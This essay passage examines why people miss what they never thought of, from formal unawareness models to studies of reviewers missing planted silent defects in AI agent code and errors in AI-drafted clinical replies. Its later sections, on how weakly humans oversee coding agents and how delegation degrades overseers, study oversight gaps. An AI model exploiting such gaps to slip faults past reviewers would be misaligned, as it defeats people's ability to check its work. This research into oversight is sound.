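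This dispute leaves Caputo and Dunning's results largely unaffected, because they concern how much weight people give to what they missed, and anyone can miss things. A highly skilled lawyer overlooks less in her own field, but she may still not know how much.

### What experts notice

Experts see things that other people miss. To explain how, Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied intelligence officers, and his colleagues propose that people make sense of a situation by fitting it to a frame, which can be a story, a map, a plan or a familiar type of case. The frame affects which details people notice and what they expect to find next. When details clash with the frame, people may adjust it, explain the clash away or look for a different frame. On this account, experts and beginners reason in much the same way, but experts have more frames, and more detailed ones.

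A frame can make an absence noticeable because it comes with expectations. Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire in a small house. The fire didn't respond as it should have, the living room was too hot, and the fire was too quiet for that much heat. The lieutenant felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in the basement. He hadn't known the house had one, but he knew enough about kitchen fires to see that this wasn't behaving like one.

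An experienced kennel broker might feel the same unease about an agreement that covers the lease and the equipment but not permission to trade. The general practitioner also has a frame, the sale of a small business, and the draft fitted it well. A frame can help people notice some things and miss others, and when a draft fits the frame well, they have no reason to look for another one.

Klein's work relies largely on interviewing experienced people and watching them work. This is a good way to learn how experts describe their thinking, but it gives a poor idea of how often they are right, because a dramatic success is easier to remember than an uneasy feeling that came to nothing. The garage mechanics also show that a list written by someone else can mislead experts.

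Even a little training can teach people to spot one kind of error while they still miss most errors of another kind. In a study that Dunning describes, Watts, Rush and Wright had first-year nursing students dress a wound and then watch a video of it with an instructor. Of the contamination errors the instructor identified, the students spotted 92% of those involving gloves, but only 15% of those involving swabs and 24% of those involving cleaning solutions. A student who caught nearly every glove error could reasonably think she was good at spotting contamination.

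### What a first course does to confidence

Atir and Dunning (2025) found in *Learning More Than You Can Know* that learning the basics of a subject can make people less aware of how much of it they don't know. They asked students how familiar they were with a list of finance terms, some of which the researchers had made up. Over a semester, students in an introductory finance course increased their claimed knowledge of the invented terms by 56%, compared with 8% for students in a class on another subject, according to *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (INFORMS, 2025), a release from the journal's publisher.

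The finance students were also more confident that they could answer questions about the invented terms, even when the researchers gave them an incentive to be accurate. A course in psychology and law had a similar effect on claims to knowledge, and the claims were still higher two years later. Students choose their courses, so the classes might have differed in other ways. Atir and Dunning therefore randomly assigned online participants to a short lesson on GPS or on something else. Those who had the GPS lesson claimed more knowledge of made-up GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the lesson had not covered, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores on a test of that material.

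Atir and Dunning give two reasons for this. People who have taken a course start to think they know the field and assume anything in it must be familiar. They also know just enough to guess what an unfamiliar term means, and the guess feels like knowledge. Dunning had earlier called this "reach-around" knowledge. In a survey by Graeff that Dunning cites, people were more willing to claim knowledge of nonexistent Barjolet cheeses than of nonexistent Thompson drill bits, presumably because they knew something about French cheese.

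Complete ignorance can be safer than a little knowledge. Dunning observes that hardly anyone would offer to perform a heart bypass on a friend, because they have no idea where to begin, but plenty of people will rewire their own house after watching a neighbour do it. The kennel lawyer was more like the people who rewire their houses. He would have sent his client to an engineer if she had asked him to design the kennel's drains, but he had handled enough leases and small companies to think he could manage the sale of a kennel.

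These findings complicate the advice that professionals should learn a little about many neighbouring fields to recognise when to call a specialist. An afternoon's course on business licensing might have saved the kennel sale, but it might also have made the lawyer more confident about food hygiene certificates and planning consents that the course never mentioned. However, Atir and Dunning's experiments tested whether people would claim to know made-up terms, not whether they would ask for help at work, such as by ringing the council.

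Telling students what a course leaves out may matter more than what it covers. *Opportunities for Self-Evaluation Increase Student Calibration in an Introductory Biology Course* (Osterhage, Usher and colleagues, 2019) reports that practice in judging their own work brought biology students' estimates closer to their actual performance. This practice uses material a teacher has set and marked, so it can't be relied on to reveal a topic that nobody raised. Atir and Dunning recommend that teachers also discuss explicitly what a course doesn't cover. For a lawyer, the most valuable page in the licensing course might be a list of the permits it left out and the offices that issue them.

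## Can anyone reason about a possibility they have not thought of?

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates and Meno fail to define virtue, and Meno asks how anyone can search for a thing without knowing what it is, or recognize it if they happen to find it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma. People have no need to search for what they know, and they can't search for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

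The dilemma does not apply to known unknowns. If the kennel lawyer asks whether the landlord will transfer the lease, he will recognise the answer. He cannot do this for the licence because he has no question about it.

Plato's solution was that the soul already has the knowledge and only needs to recollect it. Socrates demonstrates this by asking an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy suggests doubling the sides, sees that this makes the area four times as large, tries sides one and a half times as long, and finally admits that he doesn't know. Socrates then draws the diagonal, and the boy soon agrees that a square built on that line has twice the area. The boy could recognise the answer, but he needed Socrates to draw the line. The lawyer would have recognised the licence problem just as quickly if a colleague had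 mentioned it.

### Why zero is the wrong number

Missing a possibility is different from judging it very unlikely, because a missed possibility is never given a probability. Bayesians, who represent degrees of confidence as probabilities, start from a list of possibilities and divide a total of 1 among them. Suppose the lawyer considers only two outcomes, and gives a probability of 0.6 to his client opening on day one and 0.4 to the landlord holding her up. These add up to 1, so he has left no probability for a lapsed licence.

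Giving the lapse a probability of zero would misdescribe the lawyer, because it would mean he had considered the lapse and ruled it out. Zero would also be permanent under conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, which sets his new confidence in B after learning A to P(A and B) / P(A). If P(B) starts at zero, P(A and B) is also zero, so no evidence can raise his confidence in B, whereas a real lawyer changes his mind as soon as he hears about the licence.

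Decision theorists often measure a person's confidence by the bets they would accept. Steele and Stefánsson point out that this is difficult for a possibility the person has not thought of, because offering the bet reveals it. For example, offering the lawyer a bet on whether the licence will survive the sale would tell him about the licence.

### A proof that nobody is unaware of anything

Economists also have a model of knowledge that doesn't use probabilities. It lists every possible state of the world and describes what a person knows in each one. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) proves that this model cannot represent unawareness if four plausible assumptions hold. The paper's example is a man who signs a contract to build a house without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. The example comes from the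 economist Oliver Hart, who failed to foresee this when planning his own home.

Let Ω be the set of all states, and let an event E be the set of states in which some statement is true, such as "the licence lapses". K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows E, and U(E) is the set in which he is unaware of E. The sign ¬ means "not", ⊆ means "is contained in", and ∅ is the empty set. The assumptions are:

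1. U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) and U(E) ⊆ ¬K¬K(E). Someone unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it.
2. KU(E) = ∅. Nobody ever knows, of a particular E, that he is unaware of it.
3. U(E) ⊆ UU(E). Someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.
4. K(Ω) = Ω. People always know whatever is true in every state.

The first assumption depends on a strict definition of unawareness. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS because the possibility of such a disease had never occurred to her. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know.

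Now suppose that the lawyer is unaware of E, the lapse of the licence.

- By assumption 3, he is unaware of U(E), his own unawareness.
- Assumption 1 holds for every event, so it holds for U(E) too. He therefore doesn't know that he doesn't know U(E), which gives U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E).
- By assumption 2, there is no state in which he knows U(E). "He does not know U(E)" is therefore true in every state, so ¬KU(E) = Ω.
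- Putting Ω into the earlier line gives U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω). In other words, he fails to know something that is true in every state.
- By assumption 4, that never happens, so ¬K(Ω) = ∅ and U(E) = ∅.

The lawyer can't be unaware of the licence after all, and the same steps work for any other event.

Dropping assumption 4 doesn't help much, even though it looks like the weak point because real people don't know every logical truth. Suppose we replace it with the assumption that people who know one thing also know whatever follows from it. Dekel and colleagues show that a person who is unaware of even one thing then knows nothing at all. A much weaker replacement is that anyone aware of E knows trivial truths about it, such as "E implies E". Under that assumption, a person who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

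Dekel and colleagues trace the trouble to the standard model's use of the same states both as the economist's description of how the world might be and as the possibilities in the person's own mind. If the lawyer has never thought of the licence, the possibilities in his mind should contain nothing about it, true or false.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; final version 2006) builds a model on this idea. It replaces the single set of states, in which every statement is either true or false, with several sets, some with a richer vocabulary than others. The real situation belongs to a rich set whose vocabulary includes the licence, while the lawyer reasons with a poorer set that includes only the price and the lease.

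The proof then breaks at its third step. The sentence "He does not know that he is unaware of the licence" is true in every state that mentions licences. But the states in the lawyer's mind don't mention them, so he can fail to know that the sentence is true without failing to know anything he could put into words. The repair keeps the assumptions about knowledge and unawareness, though in restated form. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, prefers to keep the single set of states and revise assumption 4, so theorists still disagree about what to give up.

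### Knowing that something is missing

The second assumption still allows the lawyer to know that he is unaware of something. It rules out only his knowing that he is unaware of the licence, because he would then have the licence in mind. Dekel and colleagues likewise call it quite plausible that a person knows there is something he is unaware of, but unreasonable that he knows exactly what.

Such knowledge can affect what people do. Steele and Stefánsson describe a test devised by the economist Evan Piermont, in which someone chooses among every plan they can think of, including conditional plans such as "if this happens, do that". A person who believed the list was complete would have no reason to pay to postpone the choice, because a conditional plan would already cover whatever they might learn. Someone who pays anyway expects to think of something new. A lawyer who insists on two weeks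 between signing and completion could be acting sensibly even if he cannot name anything he is waiting for.

### What goes into the catch-all?

The lawyer can represent this suspicion by adding a catch-all hypothesis to his list, "something I have not thought of". He then needs to decide how much probability to give it and how to change that probability as evidence comes in.

The evidence is hard to use because a hypothesis has to describe something before anyone can say how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Suppose that before reading the draft, the lawyer gives a probability of 0.7 to "the agreement is sound", 0.2 to "it has a fault of a kind I know" and 0.1 to the catch-all. He reads it and finds nothing wrong. A sound agreement would always pass, and he estimates that one with a familiar kind of fault would pass one time in five. He can't make the same estimate for an agreement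 with a fault he had never thought of, because the catch-all doesn't describe the fault.

If an agreement with an unfamiliar fault would always pass the reading, Bayes' rule raises the catch-all from 10% to about 12%, because the reading has made familiar faults less likely without ruling out any unfamiliar ones. If such an agreement would pass only one time in ten, perhaps because unfamiliar faults tend to leave odd wording, the catch-all falls to about 1%. The lawyer can't choose between these figures without knowing what sort of fault the catch-all contains. He can still compare the two hypotheses he understands, because the odds of a sound agreement against one with a familiar fault rise from 7:2 to 35:2 whatever he assumes about the catch-all.

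Steele and Stefánsson have a deeper worry about a catch-all that covers every possibility a person has missed. Understanding "everything else" seems to require some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which an unaware person lacks. Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for a broad class of things the person suspects they have left out. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends the orthodox approach and argues that the objection to catch-alls fails. On de Canson's view, becoming aware of a possibility means learning to distinguish cases one had lumped together.

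### When a new possibility turns up

Once a colleague mentions the licence, the lawyer has to give that possibility some probability. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed taking it from all the old possibilities in proportion, so that their probabilities relative to one another stay the same. If the new possibility gets probability q, each old probability is multiplied by 1 − q. With q at 0.1, the lawyer's 0.6 becomes 0.54 and his 0.4 becomes 0.36, which keeps the ratio at 3 to 2.

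The rule is appealing because the lawyer seems to learn nothing about whether the landlord is slow from hearing about licences. But it doesn't specify where he should get the 0.1. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that the rule leaves the new probabilities partly undetermined, and add an assumption to narrow them down.

It can also be unclear which probabilities should stay in proportion. Perhaps, when the lawyer gave 0.6 to "she opens on day one", he had judged only that the landlord would agree in time. A lapsed licence could then stop her opening on day one even if the landlord agrees, so the whole 0.1 should come out of the 0.6.

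| Outcome | Before | If the lapse is a separate new outcome | If the lapse splits the first outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| She opens on day one | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| The landlord holds her up | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| The lapsed licence holds her up | Not considered | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality does not always require keeping the old ratios. A new idea can change how a person understands the old ones, so it may not be possible to separate the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples from the philosopher Anna Mahtani by separating two stages. People first have to revise their view of what is possible, and only then can they use a rule such as Karni and Vierø's to work out how confident to be in each possibility. That seems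 right for the kennel example, where the arithmetic is easy once the lawyer has decided what his 0.6 meant.

After overlooking something as basic as a licence to trade, the lawyer might also reasonably doubt how much he knows about landlords, and so lose confidence in his original figures. Schipper (2025) shows that a person who is even slightly unsure of their starting probabilities may not appear to keep the old ratios, and suggests a version of the rule that lets them replace those probabilities with a different set.

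### Learning from what earlier people missed

People can decide how much probability to give the catch-all by looking at how often others in a similar position missed something. The philosopher Kyle Stanford made this kind of argument about science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the right theory. Stanford argued that they had repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories about as well.

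One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin, who supposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parents and children might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material. If scientists as good as Darwin missed serious alternatives, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

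The philosopher Michael Devitt replied that scientific methods have improved, so past failures are a poor guide to the present. Stanford has since argued that peer review and competition for grants may make modern scientists less willing to explore unusual theories. They disagree about how closely today's scientists resemble earlier ones, and a lawyer who tries the same reasoning has to ask how closely his past work resembles his next job. If something unforeseen came up in two of his last ten business sales, that is some evidence about the eleventh, but less if the first ten were all cafés and the eleventh is not.

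His record also includes only the omissions that came to light, not the missing clauses that never mattered or haven't mattered yet, so two in ten is probably too low. People seem inclined to estimate even lower, as the garage mechanics did when they underestimated "all other problems". A later section covers methods that use the overlap between separate reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems remain.

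### Planning for a surprise

Steele and Stefánsson think that people can plan for possibilities they can't name, using much the same reasoning as for any other risk. Their main example is solar radiation management, a largely untried way of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. A policymaker lists the outcomes she can foresee in a table, and in every one she would prefer to go ahead. But she decides against it because of the table's final column, headed with question marks, which stands for outcomes she can't foresee.

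An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose she gives the foreseen outcomes a probability of 0.9 and thinks that, if one of them occurred, going ahead would be 10 units better than holding back. She gives the unforeseen outcomes a probability of 0.1 and thinks going ahead would then be 100 units worse. The expected gain from going ahead is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, so she holds back. An observer who knew her probabilities and her preferences over the foreseen outcomes could infer from her refusal that she expects the unforeseen ones to be bad.

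The policymaker can base the −100 on history. If the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have usually disrupted nature and society for the worse, she has a reason to expect the same here, though she can't say what the disruption would be. Karni and Vierø (2016) also give probabilities and values to consequences that people can't yet imagine. Steele and Stefánsson read them as basing the value of the unknown on how much a person likes surprises, and object that the policymaker's other experience should count as well.

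Comparing foreseen with unforeseen outcomes works only if some of the foreseen ones are fully described. If the policymaker suspects that she has overlooked a distinction that applies to every outcome on her list, she has no fully described outcome to compare the unforeseen ones with. Steele and Stefánsson concede that their method then can't recover her attitude to what she has missed.

Expecting to learn something can also limit how confident a person should be now. Steele and Stefánsson defend a version of a principle called Reflection, under which a person's confidence today should match the confidence they expect to have later, averaged over what they might learn. If the lawyer is sure that another week's thought would leave him less happy with the agreement, he should be less happy with it now.

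### Do missed considerations leave us clueless?

The policymaker's decision depended heavily on the −100 she assigned to the unforeseen harm. If she had put the harm at 50, going ahead would have been better by 4, and if she had put it at 150, going ahead would have been worse by 6. If nothing in her experience favours one of these figures over the others, she has no good reason to go ahead or to hold back.

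*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times, are always in this position. The argument has three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on these grounds, a person needs a reason to expect that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences would rate it higher. Second, a person whose picture of the consequences is too coarse has no such reason. Third, everyone's picture is too coarse, because the consequences stretch over the whole future and people keep discovering considerations that show a seemingly good plan to be bad. DiGiovanni holds that rules such as honesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people, and so doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

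DiGiovanni put the point to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, in an online exchange about "crucial considerations", meaning ones that could overturn a whole strategy. He said that anyone who properly allowed for the considerations still missing should regard themselves as clueless about how to reduce AI risk. Wei Dai agreed with the direction of the argument but not with all of it. He thought humanity should not be attempting the transition to advanced AI now. He argued that stopping would change the world least, so it would be the easiest course to predict and the least likely to produce unforeseen complications. People could then look patiently for the crucial considerations, and go ahead only once they seemed to have found the most important ones.

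Wei Dai's position is similar to that of the policymaker who holds back. It assumes that smaller changes bring fewer surprises, which is often true, but Steele and Stefánsson's book contains a counterexample. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the familiar alternative was imported coal, and few people anywhere knew that burning coal could warm the planet. The established technology had the larger unknown harm. Wei Dai's plan also requires a way to tell when people have searched enough, and those who have stopped finding crucial considerations may only have run out of ideas.

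People often answer DiGiovanni that unforeseen benefits and harms cancel out, so we can go by the effects we can estimate. He replies that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. One commenter on his post objected that any information about the direction of the error should be used to improve the estimate. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions, with no clear way to weigh them.

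Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised what seems to be a harder objection. He argued that ordinary decisions also involve vague models and missing considerations, yet nobody thinks people are clueless about those. DiGiovanni's answer is that people are clueless when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the gaps. He trusts people's judgment when they understand well how their actions produce results and have a record of success in similar cases. He thinks they have neither for the far future. In an *AMA* (2026), an online question-and-answer session, he said this was mostly because people had not yet developed the relevant theory, which leaves open the possibility that they could.

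By DiGiovanni's test, the kennel sale is a problem people can handle. The lawyer can't list what he has missed, but lawyers have handled many sales of small businesses, and the council can tell him what usually goes wrong when a kennel is sold. If he makes completion conditional on the buyer having every permission she needs to trade, the clause will protect her even if one of them is a permit he has never heard of.

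## How often do people miss faults in AI work that nothing signals?

Researchers can count the faults that reviewers miss only if they know where the faults are, so they often plant them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues planted faults in an experiment with an AI coding agent and 36 people who knew at least basic Python (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026).

Each participant completed six short programming tasks. For each task, a written brief gave all the requirements for one piece of code, such as a function that adds up what a member owes, and the agent wrote the code directly into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and ask the agent about it. Before they handed it over, the code had to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The researchers told them at the start that these checks covered only basic functions, so code could pass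 and still be wrong.

The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained a fault that made the checks fail, and a comment explained it. In the last two, it contained a silent defect but passed the checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%.

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
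|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in the same room | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended more than one class from the later lists | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading in the file, not the latest by time | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps the first request in the file, not the earliest by time | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
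| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capital letters | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when it sorts them | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up charges and refunds | Ignores the refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The 39% is an average for these six faults, and results varied so much between tasks that six others could have produced a very different figure. Confidence varied much less. Participants missed a silent defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Similarly, the words that Caputo and Dunning's Boggle players missed did not lower their opinion of themselves.

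### Where the checking went wrong

Few participants simply accepted what the agent gave them. In 65 of the 71 attempts they did some checking beyond the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each attempt step by step, and their counts show what happened in the 43 misses:

- In 6, the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone.
- In 23, the participant checked in a general way, for instance by rerunning the example in the brief or asking the agent to look over its own code.
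- In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the fault.
- In 5, the participant ran a test that exposed the fault but didn't realise what the result meant.
- In 4, the participant recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault. In the refund task, exposing it took a specific test. Rerunning the brief's example, or even running a sensible test with a cancelled charge, might not reveal that the code ignored refunds. But anyone who entered a charge and a refund of the same amount would see that the total wasn't zero.

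Participants who fixed a silent defect took an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% compared with 43%), when they may have been reading and thinking. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewing finds more faults. The researchers couldn't reliably tell a good review from a bad one using eye movements or heart rate.

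People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indication of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. They gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect could have made them feel more thorough. Still, a reviewer who notices that she has checked something less carefully than usual has a reason to go back to it, even if she feels confident.

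### Who noticed the faults

Knowledge of Python seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1%, and the seven advanced ones 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups are small (the beginners fixed two defects out of twelve), and participants rated their own proficiency, but the pattern is to be expected. More surprisingly, people who often gave AI agents long tasks were not detectably better at catching the faults than people who rarely did.

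After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second half, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They did extra checking about as often but recognised faults far more often. Practice may account for some of the gain. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Seeing their results therefore helped people find faults but didn't make them noticeably more cautious about faults they might still be missing.

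A visible failure also seemed to put people on their guard, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a single success undoes most of the benefit of a visible failure. People who use AI regularly gave the researchers a similar account in separate interviews. One had grown careless until an AI system cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it".

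The experiment doesn't measure how often people miss faults at work. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and one participant suspected after the first round that the questions contained traps, so people may have been more suspicious than usual. On the other hand, little depended on the code, and another participant admitted to putting in less effort for that reason.

A larger difference from the kennel licence case is that participants had every requirement in a brief they could reopen at any time. The experiment therefore measured how often people miss a fault in something they have been told to check. The kennel lawyer had no such brief, so he would presumably have done worse, but the experiment could not measure how much worse.

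### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied primary-care physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two thirds of these drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The programmers failed to fix a similar share of silent defects (61%), but the tasks were so different that the similarity may well be a coincidence.

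The medical reference service epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. If that range covers all the faulty drafts, the physicians were not especially bad at noticing omissions, which they missed about as often as wrong facts.

A doctor needs medical knowledge to catch either a false sentence about a drug or a missing warning in an AI's reply. The false sentence can read just as smoothly as a true one, so she has to know the right answer to spot the error. To notice the missing warning, she has to know that the reply should contain one. The kennel lawyer likewise needed legal knowledge to catch either the missing licence or the void ban on competing.

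*For the record* reviews software that listens to appointments and drafts the clinical notes. Drawing on simulation studies, it concludes, by contrast, that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the clinician must recognise what is absent. The review also reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a far better result than the physicians or the programmers achieved. One likely reason is that clinicians who check notes of their own appointments can compare the draft with their memory of the conversation. Speech-recognition errors may also be easier to see, since a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense.

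### Does finding an omission mean redoing the work?

Williams argues that omissions differ in kind from other errors. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a legal database, but nothing in a draft points to the decisive case it leaves out. On this view, a lawyer can find that case only by redoing the research the tool was supposed to do, so reviewing the draft can't, even in principle, satisfy the duty to check for omissions. A judge in New York has identified AI-generated filings that ignore binding appeal-court decisions as a major concern.

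Both steps of Williams's argument are too strong. The argument implies that delegating saves much less work than it seems to, at least for anyone responsible for what the draft leaves out.

A draft often contains clues to what is missing. The kennel agreement transfers existing bookings to the buyer, which makes sense only if she can take in dogs as soon as she owns the business. A lawyer who knew that licences can lapse might have stopped at that clause and wondered what gave her the right to board dogs. Klein's fire lieutenant similarly noticed that a kitchen fire was too quiet. Such clues are useless to a reader without the right expectations, so Williams's claim holds for the kennel lawyer but not for every lawyer.

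People can sometimes find an omission without redoing the work. The programmers could enter two numbers and discover that the code ignored refunds, which is much quicker than rewriting the function. They could do this because they knew from the brief, independently of the agent's work, what the code had to do. A lawyer with a reliable list of everything a kennel sale must deal with could likewise check the agreement against it.

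An independent list is only a partial exception, because somebody has to make it. For an ordinary business sale, other people may have already made one. For a legal brief on an unusual point, the research is meant to produce the complete list of binding cases, so Williams's argument is persuasive here. The reader must also be able to turn each entry on a list into a suitable test. All 12 people who worked on the class timetable had the requirements in front of them, but only one found and fixed the fault.

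Redoing the work may not be enough either. If the kennel lawyer had written the agreement himself, he would have left out the licence, because he still wouldn't have thought of it. A second attempt reveals an omission only when it draws on something the first attempt lacked, such as another person's experience, a different source or a list somebody else wrote. An AI reviewer might provide this, which a later section covers.

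### What developers check in practice

Experiments on planted faults show what people miss when someone is watching them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 to find out how they supervise coding agents in their ordinary jobs. Most had at least seven years of programming experience and used agents every day. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

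The developers do much of their supervising before the agent starts. They write standing instructions, list files that the agent must never delete, draft a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. One developer found that an unsupervised agent would make an important technical decision, forget it some hours later and make a different one, which left the project inconsistent.

These precautions depend on what the developer can foresee. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that people set limits according to failures they had already met or could imagine. Developers also weigh requirements such as security and ease of maintenance without putting them into words, then discover that the agent has ignored them. These are unknown knowns, like the opening date that the kennel lawyer left out of his instructions. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, depends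 less on foresight because it can contain damage from failures that nobody anticipated.

Once the agent is running, the developers rarely watch it. They review the result afterwards, and most use shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it.
- They treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct, because test results are quicker to read than code.
- They skim the output, the agent's summary of its changes or the names of the functions.
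- They trust the agent when the subject is new to them.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it all "looked legit".

A missing requirement can get past all of these shortcuts. If the plan never mentions refunds, the code may well ignore them, the tests may not cover them, and the agent's summary will match both because they all have the same gap. One developer thought people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the specification captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but it requires somebody to have thought of everything they want.

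Not everyone takes the shortcuts. Another developer reads and approves every line of serious software, because colleagues make decisions that rely on the developer knowing exactly how it works. Others let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that they will show once and throw away. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that do more than people can follow, rather than as laziness. This seems fair, especially as the developers were giving agents fairly small tasks at the time. But the interviews can't show how many faults got through, because the developers could report only the ones they eventually noticed.

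Several developers said they understood the agent's code less well than their own. One described spending "quite a bit of time" working out where to make a very small change, something like a font size.

### Does delegating wear away the knowledge that reviewers need?

That developer had lost touch with one program, but Lisanne Bainbridge raised a broader concern about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article that applies her paper to AI, explains that once a machine does the routine work, the human operator mostly watches it, and people are bad at watching for rare events. In one classic study, even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for more than about half an hour. The operator also gets less practice, so both physical and mental skills fade. When something unusual happens that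 the machine can't handle, the operator has to take over with weakened skills and a poor idea of what is going on.

Airlines deal with this through simulator training. Instructors routinely introduce faults so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand.

Someone who reviews finished work has an advantage over a pilot, because she usually has time to look things up or ask a colleague. But when an autopilot gets into trouble, the aircraft's behaviour eventually makes that obvious, whereas a silent defect in finished work may never prompt anyone to intervene. The reviewer therefore needs her knowledge even to discover that there is a problem.

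Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that good supervision takes expertise in the task, critical thinking and an up-to-date grasp of what the agent is doing. People keep these abilities by using them, and delegating gives them fewer chances to do so. As the agent improves, people need to step in less often and are less prepared when they do.

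Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train many AI systems on people's reactions to their output, and a tired reviewer may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training may produce more plans that are easy to skim, which people will then read less carefully. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't measure it.

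The evidence that people are losing skills is suggestive, not conclusive. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that found less critical thinking among people who use AI a lot, and brain recordings that showed lower connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite developers who said they struggled to stay engaged. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. But brain activity during essay writing is weak evidence of how well someone reviews a contract, and people can misjudge whether their own skills have declined. A direct test would compare how many planted faults the same reviewers caught before and after months of delegating work to AI.

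Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. A search engine returns documents for a person to judge, they argue, whereas an agent acts, so its user has to follow a whole sequence of steps as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are changing.

The coding experiment offers a little evidence on this dispute. The researchers found no association between how often participants used agents and how many silent defects they missed. Frequent users should have missed more if using agents made people worse at supervising them, or fewer if people adapted with practice. With 36 participants, the researchers could easily have overlooked a modest effect, and frequent users may differ from other people in ways that hide one.

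The same participants improved during the experiment after the researchers showed them how well their solutions had performed. Whether supervising AI dulls or sharpens a person's judgment may therefore depend on whether they find out what they missed. In ordinary work, people often don't find out, or they hear about it months later from a customer.

Of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose, regularly doing the underlying task without AI most directly targets skill loss. This takes up time that delegation was supposed to save. It also preserves only the skills a person already has, so it does little for someone who has never done the work.

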